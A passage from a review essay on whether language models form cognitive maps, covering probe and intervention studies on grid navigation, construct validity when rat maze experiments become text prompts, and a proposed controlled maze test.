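Lepori and colleagues then added examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two squares below it, and asked the models to apply the rule to a new word. The best results were about 40% on the 4 × 4 grid. When the prompt gave every word's coordinates instead of a walk, some models exceeded 75%, so the rule wasn't the main obstacle. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the structures were largely "inert", meaning that a probe could find them but the models couldn't use them.

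Written reasoning helped only partly. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5, which have since been superseded, did better than the open models when the words formed a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. When the prompt included the coordinates, the Gemini models reached about the maximum possible score.

### A grid before and after reasoning

In those experiments, the model had to infer the grid. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead showed the model the whole grid at every step. They used GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. It read a text picture of the grid, which ranged in size from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, wrote its reasoning, and chose one move.

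The experimenters used probes to predict from the model's activity whether each square held a wall, open floor, the agent or the goal. They call the decoded layout a cognitive map. On 11 × 11 grids, a probe with a hidden layer got 75.7% of squares right, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The maps were blurred, with several squares near the agent marked as the agent. Even on the largest grids, however, the best guess for the position of the agent or the goal was less than two squares off on average.

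After the model had reasoned, the decoded map's overall accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while accuracy in decoding the model's next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Sequences of five or more moves were hard to decode both before and after reasoning, but were easier to decode before. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity away from the surroundings and towards the next action.

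The model may still have had its map despite this result. One measurement used the last three tokens of the prompt, and the other used the last three before the move. The states at the prompt's tokens don't change as the model reasons, so whatever they contained was still there afterwards. Repeating that information at the tokens just before a move may have been less necessary.

The decoded maps helped explain some mistakes. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% would have been right on the decoded one. Some of these would have matched by chance, since there are only four moves and often more than one is good. Interventions were less successful. Changing the activity in a single layer at the tokens the probes had read had no effect on the model's moves. Changing every layer at once affected the moves, but only at the tokens that described the grid or at the token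 just before the move.

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with the same model in a single 9 × 9 grid containing a key and a locked door. A probe identified the agent's exact square 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. Its guess was within one square 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% after.

Over the same interval, the model's moves came to fit the decoded beliefs better. The average gap in expected value between the best move and the chosen move, given the probe's estimate of the agent's position, fell from 0.467 to 0.268. But a vaguer belief tends to shrink this gap by itself, because averaging over many possible squares makes the moves' expected values more similar. The values were also rough estimates from the model's own choices, and they predicted only 45.2% of new moves after reasoning, compared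 with 25% for guessing.

The interventions show why a successful probe isn't enough. Okcu and colleagues could predict how firmly the model had settled on a move from its activity over the last 12 or so reasoning tokens, with a correlation of 0.77. Yet pushing that activity towards a particular move produced the move only 3.6% of the time, the same as a random push. Replacing all of the activity in that stretch worked 20.8% of the time. Adding one written sentence in favour of the model's second choice changed the preferred move in every case where the model was less than 70% sure, and in 62.5% of cases where it was at least 95% sure. For this agent, the written reasoning seems to matter more than any summary of it the experimenters could find in one place.

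### Why the results differ

The four main studies used very different models and tasks:

| Study | Weights | Size of the environment | What the model reads | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | 0.6 to 70 billion | 3 people or things | Two stated relationships | Mostly separate links |
| Baumgartner and colleagues | 124 million | 16 places in training | A walk with directions | A layout, but only after training on random walks |
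| Park and colleagues | 8 billion in the main tests | 10 to 50 words in most tests | A walk or pairs, without directions | A graph |
| Arghal and colleagues | About 20 billion | 49 to 225 squares | A picture of the whole grid | A blurred copy of the picture |

Model size probably isn't the main reason some models form a clear layout and others form mostly links. Baumgartner and colleagues' three models were the same size, but only one formed a clear layout. Qin and colleagues found mostly links in models of very different sizes, as long as the models could do the task.

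Training is a better explanation. The foraging model was trained only on a million square grids, so coordinates were useful in every example. A general language model is trained on text about families, companies and genes as well as places. Few of these fit on a square grid, but links can represent all of them. Familiar structures might be an exception, and Qin and colleagues suggest that some feature of the training text could explain the odd results in family trees.

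Different kinds of storage are also useful for different tasks. Someone told that a library is east of a museum, and the museum west of a station, can't tell whether the library is east of the station. The statements don't fix a position for each place, so there is no layout to store. A walk that gives every move does fix the positions, and completing a 12-step loop by following one link at a time would take many steps. But this difference can't fully explain the results, because one of Qin and colleagues' settings used exact differences in age, such as one year older, which place everyone on a single scale, and the models still relied mostly on links.

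Part of the disagreement is about the word "map". Only the foraging model has a candidate map by Warren's standard. In the wider sense, stored links count as a map if the model can use them to answer new questions. Qin and colleagues' models could do this within their tiny families, but Lepori and colleagues' models mostly couldn't, even though their states were much more maplike. Arghal and colleagues' decoded grid is a map in a still weaker sense, because the model was given the original and never had to piece it together. The successor-like signals in Llama raise the further possibility of a successor table, which would also give neighbouring places similar states.

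Qin and colleagues' splice would also work on a walk. A large language model could read two walks that differ only in their first move, and the experimenter could transfer the model's states for everything after that move, including the final punctuation, from one walk to the other. The experimenter would then ask the model which direction leads straight back to the start. A model that had stored separate links should answer according to the first move of the walk that received the states, while one that had stored positions should answer according to the walk the states came from.

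## Whether a text prompt still tests what the maze tested

Researchers can probe or splice the internal states of an open model such as Llama, but the companies behind the strongest models keep the weights private. Outsiders who want to know whether those models have cognitive maps can only send prompts and read the answers. What the answers mean depends on construct validity, and a sound maze experiment can lose its validity when someone rewrites it as text. A false pass credits a subject with a map it doesn't have, and a false failure misses a map it does have. The rewriting makes both possible:

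| In the maze | In the prompt | Most likely error |
|---|---|---|
| The rat learns by walking | The model reads a description | False pass |
| Hunger and effort decide which route is best | An instruction names the goal | False failure |
| The rat works out which places connect | The text lists the connections | False pass |
| The rat has never heard of the experiment | The training text includes the classic experiments | False pass |
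| The rat answers by running | The model interprets sentences and answers in words | False failure |
| Control animals run the same maze | People usually did a different version of the task | Either |

### From walking to reading

People in the experiments behind CogEval saw one state at a time, while CogEval's models were given a description of the whole building in one paragraph. In the preprint, Momennejad and colleagues acknowledged this difference but argued that the text conveys the same structure, and that both people and models then have to find the goal and work out a route. They believed that this "sufficiently addresses these differences", but the published version omits that sentence.

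Their defence is still reasonable for one ability, which they define as using known connections to piece together a plan. They care about what a system can do, whether or not it works like a person. On that definition, it doesn't matter how the model got the connections. But Tolman's rats also had to form their knowledge of the maze from separate experiences, and a ready-made description can't test that.

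A model can do well at one of these and badly at the other. Rane and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should test language models with the methods of animal psychology. Their example is transitive inference, which means concluding that A is bigger than C after learning that A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C. According to a draft of the paper, GPT-4o was right 92% of the time when a prompt stated such relations between seven random strings.

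In another version, seven words had a hidden order. On each trial, GPT-4o chose between two words that were next to each other in the order and was then told whether it was right. It mastered each pair within three to five trials. When it had to choose between words that had never appeared together, it scored 40%, about what guessing would produce.

This comparison changed two things, because the trials also removed the word "bigger". GPT-4o therefore had no hint that the words had an order. Animals get no such hint either, but a version with trials and a hint would show which change hurt performance.

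For mazes, the control is to teach the same graph in several ways: as a list of corridors, as a record of someone else's walk, and as a walk that the model takes itself. Each version has to reveal every corridor, or the model may fail for lack of information. *Thinking on Maps* took a similar precaution when it compared ways to explore a city grid, having its agents explore until they had visited every place of interest at least once.

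A list of connections also spares the model from working out which places are the same, because room 3 has the same name every time it appears. A rat that returns to a junction from another side has to recognise it. This extra help makes a pass weaker evidence that the model has a cognitive map. It also makes a failure stronger evidence that the model lacks one, since the model was given every fact, although poor search could also explain the failure.

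Room names help a model recognize when it has returned to a room. An experimenter can remove that help by describing what each room looks like instead, and by making several rooms look alike. Suppose the model moves one room north, then one east, one south and one west. It has read five descriptions but visited only four rooms, because the last move brought it back to the start. If it says it visited five rooms, it has treated every description as a new place.

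### An instruction in place of hunger

A rat that isn't hungry may know the way to the food and stay where it is. Hunger was only a way to get the rat to show what it knew, so it hardly matters for these tests that language models get an instruction instead, even though following an instruction isn't the same as wanting food. The model seems to represent the goal. In the grids that Arghal and colleagues used, a probe correctly identified 83% to 99% of goal squares from the model's activity.

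A text prompt may not test what the maze tested if its instruction leaves out something the rat's body supplied. Running takes effort, so a hungry rat with two routes to the same food has a reason to take the shorter one. A model has no such reason unless the prompt provides one.

CogEval's main shortcut prompt is flawed. It asks which room to enter from the lobby to reach the path that makes the most money, but the old route through rooms 2 and 4 and the new one through room 7 both end at the chest in room 6, so both make 50 dollars.

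The new route is better than the old one only if the model prefers fewer steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the old route is worth 0.9² × 50 = 40.5 and the new one 0.9 × 50 = 45. With a discount factor of 1, both are worth 50. The prompt doesn't mention effort or time, and it reminds the model that it can choose only one path to the most money.

Momennejad and colleagues say the best solution in this condition requires finding a shortcut, which suggests that only room 7 counted as correct. If so, a perfect planner with no preference for short routes would choose at random between rooms 2 and 7 and score 50%. GPT-4 scored 56% and GPT-3.5 scored 52%. Both scores are averages that include other graphs, so we can't tell how much of the shortfall came from the wording.

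A model that always names the newest door would get full marks on the same prompt without comparing any routes.

Charging one dollar for each door would fix the first problem. The old route has three doors and leaves 47 dollars, while the new one has two and leaves 48. To detect a model that picks the new door only because it is new, the experimenter could add a version in which room 7 leads through rooms 8 and 9 to room 6. The new route would then have four doors and leave 46 dollars, so the correct answer would be room 2.

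A price also gives the model a reason to consider distance without instructing it to look for a shortcut. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, describes a trade-off in how much instruction to give. A model given too little may answer a question the researcher didn't mean to ask, while one given too much may only be following instructions.

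### Mazes the model has read about

Tolman's experiments are described in many textbooks, which are in the training data. To guard against contamination, Momennejad and colleagues wrote new prompts and avoided BIG-bench, an older collection of tests that OpenAI had flagged as contaminated. Their prompts are now online, which weakens this defence.

It also doesn't stop a model from using similar questions it has seen before. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a NeurIPS 2025 lecture, Mitchell distinguishes contamination from "approximate retrieval", Subbarao Kambhampati's term for working out an answer from similar examples in the training data. For example, a model that has read many puzzles may have learned that a door mentioned late in the story is usually the one that matters.

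The model can't use that knowledge to identify the best door in a newly generated maze if the late door is sometimes the wrong one. The control is therefore to use new random mazes, half of which break the usual plot. A model that relies on the plot will do well on the mazes that follow it and badly on the rest.

Unusual material can also cause false failures. Martha Lewis and Mitchell gave GPT models letter puzzles with a scrambled alphabet. People did about as well as with the normal alphabet, but the models did much worse, which seemed to show that they couldn't really reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which language models did badly without a tool. Millière and Rathkopf use this dispute in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (2024) to show that a task can be trivial for people and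 hard for a model.

In the transitive inference experiment, GPT-4o's accuracy depended on the material in the prompt. *Position* reports 97% accuracy when the prompt ranked animals by their real size, 92% with random strings, and 78% when the prompt ranked the animals in reverse. GPT-4o's training helped with the real sizes, did not help with the random strings, and contradicted the reversed ranking. Meaningless names are therefore the better choice for a maze, and the mazes that break the plot should have the same number of rooms and forks as the ones that follow it.

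### Reading the question and giving the answer

Unlike a rat in a maze, a language model has to interpret a text prompt before it can attempt the task. In *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz describe how the form of a question can hide an ability. Language models often made mistakes when adding large numbers, partly because they split the digits into awkward tokens. Forcing a model to group the digits from right to left greatly improved its performance.

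Trivial changes to a prompt can greatly affect a model's answers. Lin cites research in which formatting alone moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. In another study, changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' moral preferences. Results from a maze prompt with numbered rooms and one fixed wording may be just as sensitive to such changes.

The text also leaves out things that people learn by taking part. CogEval's prompt doesn't specify whether the visitor takes the money from the chests, whether the chests refill, or whether the money is still in the same rooms after the doors change. Most readers will assume that it is, but a model may assume something else. In an experiment Lin describes, a model learned that a product cost $8 instead of $5 and inferred that competitors' prices had changed too.

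An experimenter can detect much of this by asking easier questions in the same format, such as where room 3 leads now or how much money is in room 6. If the model gets these wrong, its choice in the lobby is weak evidence about its planning. Momennejad and colleagues asked models to list connections, but they didn't use the answers to decide which plans to score. The experimenter should also word the prompt in several ways and allow enough reasoning tokens for a full answer.

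An experimenter who tries dozens of wordings and reports only the best result can make almost any model look good. It is safer to choose the wordings in advance and report the average and spread of the scores.

A fixed habit of answering can also look like skill. Lin describes a test in which models had to judge whether a character knew that their tactless remark would hurt. An older Llama model did better than GPT-4 and people because it nearly always answered that the character didn't know. When the experimenters added stories in which the character did know, the model failed to adjust. The maze with the useless new door checks for a fixed habit in the same way.

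### People on the same text

In the published version of CogEval, Momennejad and colleagues add that they have no human scores for their text prompts. They weren't comparing models with people, which is a fair reason not to collect them, but human answers are also an easy way to test the questions themselves. If people divided evenly between rooms 2 and 7 on the shortcut prompt, the prompt would be at fault.

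Scores from the original experiments can't substitute for human scores on the text versions, because people don't handle text and pictures equally well. In SPACE, people chose the correct map far more often after seeing images than after reading arrays of characters.

A comparison can be unfair even when people and models get the same questions. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people beat language models at matching subjects and verbs in sentences with several nested clauses. The people got instructions, practice and feedback, while the models got only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

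People and models should therefore get the same text, examples and feedback. People should also be able to look back at what they have read, because a model can. Otherwise the experiment would compare a person's memory with a model's ability to consult a transcript.

### Borrowing controls from animal research

Voudouris and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't have to rediscover these problems one at a time. Animal psychologists have spent a century learning how to test minds that differ from ours, and they have both underestimated and overestimated animals' abilities. Dogs seemed unable to keep track of a reward hidden inside a moving container, until later work found that they were following the container itself. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was responding to unconscious cues from people who knew the answer. There was a similar worry that Tolman's rats were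 running towards a lamp.

Researchers can borrow a method from animal experiments even if language models have little in common with animals. They would list every other way to get the right answer, then design a test in which each of those ways gives the wrong one. The controls have to be new, since a model can't smell the food but could pick whichever room the prompt mentioned last.

Animal research also suggests using many different mazes. *Position* describes pigeons that learned to pick the picture matching a sample. With a set of 24 pictures they memorised the answers, but with sets of up to 768 they learned the general rule. Similarly, a model trained or tested on only a few buildings may not need a map to answer correctly.

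### Failures that hide an ability

Millière and Rathkopf think that researchers have become good at doubting a model's successes but accept its failures too easily. They distinguish performance, which is how well a system does on a task, from competence, which is what it could do under ideal conditions. They list three kinds of obstacle that can separate the two in a language model:

- The task may demand an unrelated skill, such as counting.
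- The model may not have enough computation, for example because it has to answer without reasoning tokens.
- Another process inside the model may interfere, as when memorised answers compete with a general method that the model has also learned.

Researchers could blame any failure on some obstacle. Latent learning researchers had the same problem when they explained away negative results after the fact. Millière and Rathkopf's account limits such excuses because an obstacle must be separate from the ability under test and must actually lower performance. Anyone who blames an obstacle should therefore be able to remove it and see the score rise.

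This makes it important to define the ability first. Search is part of planning, but poor search is an unrelated obstacle in a test of whether a model has a map. CogEval set out to measure "cognitive map and planning ability" together, which left open whether poor search should count as a lack of the ability.

Millière and Rathkopf also warn against dismissing a model's success because the model uses a method people don't. A model that adds numbers in a strange but general way can still add. By the same reasoning, a model that can find a new route in any maze navigates competently, even if it has nothing like place cells.

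I don't think their argument makes it a prejudice to look for an internal map, because they want researchers to study the methods a system uses and ignore what it is made of. "Cognitive map" names a kind of stored information, which a brain or a computer could hold in many forms. A researcher can fairly ask whether a model has that information without requiring the model to store it as a rat would.

 

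### How much evidence a claim needs

Lin argues that stronger claims need more evidence. Researchers who use a model to sort texts into categories only have to show that it does so accurately and reliably. To claim that a model can take shortcuts, they also need evidence that the prompts measure that ability. To claim that it navigates as people do, they need matching human data across different versions of the task. To claim that it explains how people navigate, they also need evidence about the processes inside the model.

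Thirty answers from GPT-4 to one question show how consistently it answers that question. They are not like answers from thirty people, because they all come from the same weights. One answer to each of thirty different mazes would give a better idea of how GPT-4 handles mazes in general.

Agreement between tests can also mislead. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that model size predicts scores so strongly that a test that seems to measure a specific ability may really measure size. If large models do better on both shortcuts and detours, that doesn't show that both tests measure a cognitive map. The evidence would be stronger if, among models of similar size, shortcut scores predicted detour scores better than they predicted arithmetic scores.

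Lin also cites a strict standard from Borsboom and colleagues, under which a test is valid only if the thing it measures exists and changes in that thing cause changes in the score. In a map test, altering the model's map should therefore alter its choice of route.

### A stronger test

An experimenter could combine these controls in one study. A program would generate 100 mazes of about 16 rooms, with meaningless names and a length for every corridor. Before being given a goal, the model would explore each maze by choosing moves, seeing only the doors of the room it is in. The experimenter would send it through any corridors it missed, so that it had walked all of them before the test.

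The model then learns that one room, G, contains 100 coins and that every metre of walking costs one coin. The best route from the start to G goes through room P and is 30 metres long. Another route goes 10 metres to room R, 20 metres to room T and 10 metres to G, which is 40 metres in total.

Next, the experimenter places the model in R, where it finds a new passage to T. In one version of the maze the passage is 2 metres long, and in the other it is 15. Back at the start, the model chooses its first door:

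| New passage from R to T | Route through P | Route through R | Correct first door |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 2 metres | 30 metres | 22 metres | R |
| 15 metres | 30 metres | 35 metres | P |

The two versions run in separate conversations that differ by one number, and the model passes a maze only if it gets both right. A model that always picks whatever is new chooses R both times, and one that repeats the old route chooses P both times, so both fail. A model that guesses between P and R passes a quarter of the mazes on average, and would pass more than 35 out of 100 only about 1% of the time. Detour tests can use the same pairing, with a closed door on the best route in one version and on the other route in the second.

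People take the same test through the same text window, with the transcript available. Some copies of the model read a list of corridors instead of exploring, while others train on the record of their exploration and then take the test without it in the prompt. All of them also answer questions about single corridors and choose the shorter of two complete routes, which requires no search.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
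|---|---|
| Wrong about single corridors | Trouble reading, remembering or answering |
| Right about corridors and complete routes, wrong about the first door | Poor search |
| Passes with a list, fails after exploring | Can use a description but can't build one from experience |
| Passes with the transcript, fails without it | Depends on the written record |
| Passes without the transcript | Has stored the corridors in a form that it can combine |

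The experimenter should fix the model version, the wordings and the scoring before the test, and keep the mazes private until it is over.

An experimenter can also use the paired mazes to test Borsboom's standard on an open model, by copying the model's internal states for the new passage from the 15-metre conversation into the 2-metre one. If the model uses what those states represent to choose its route, it should switch from R to P. A random change of the same size should not cause that switch.
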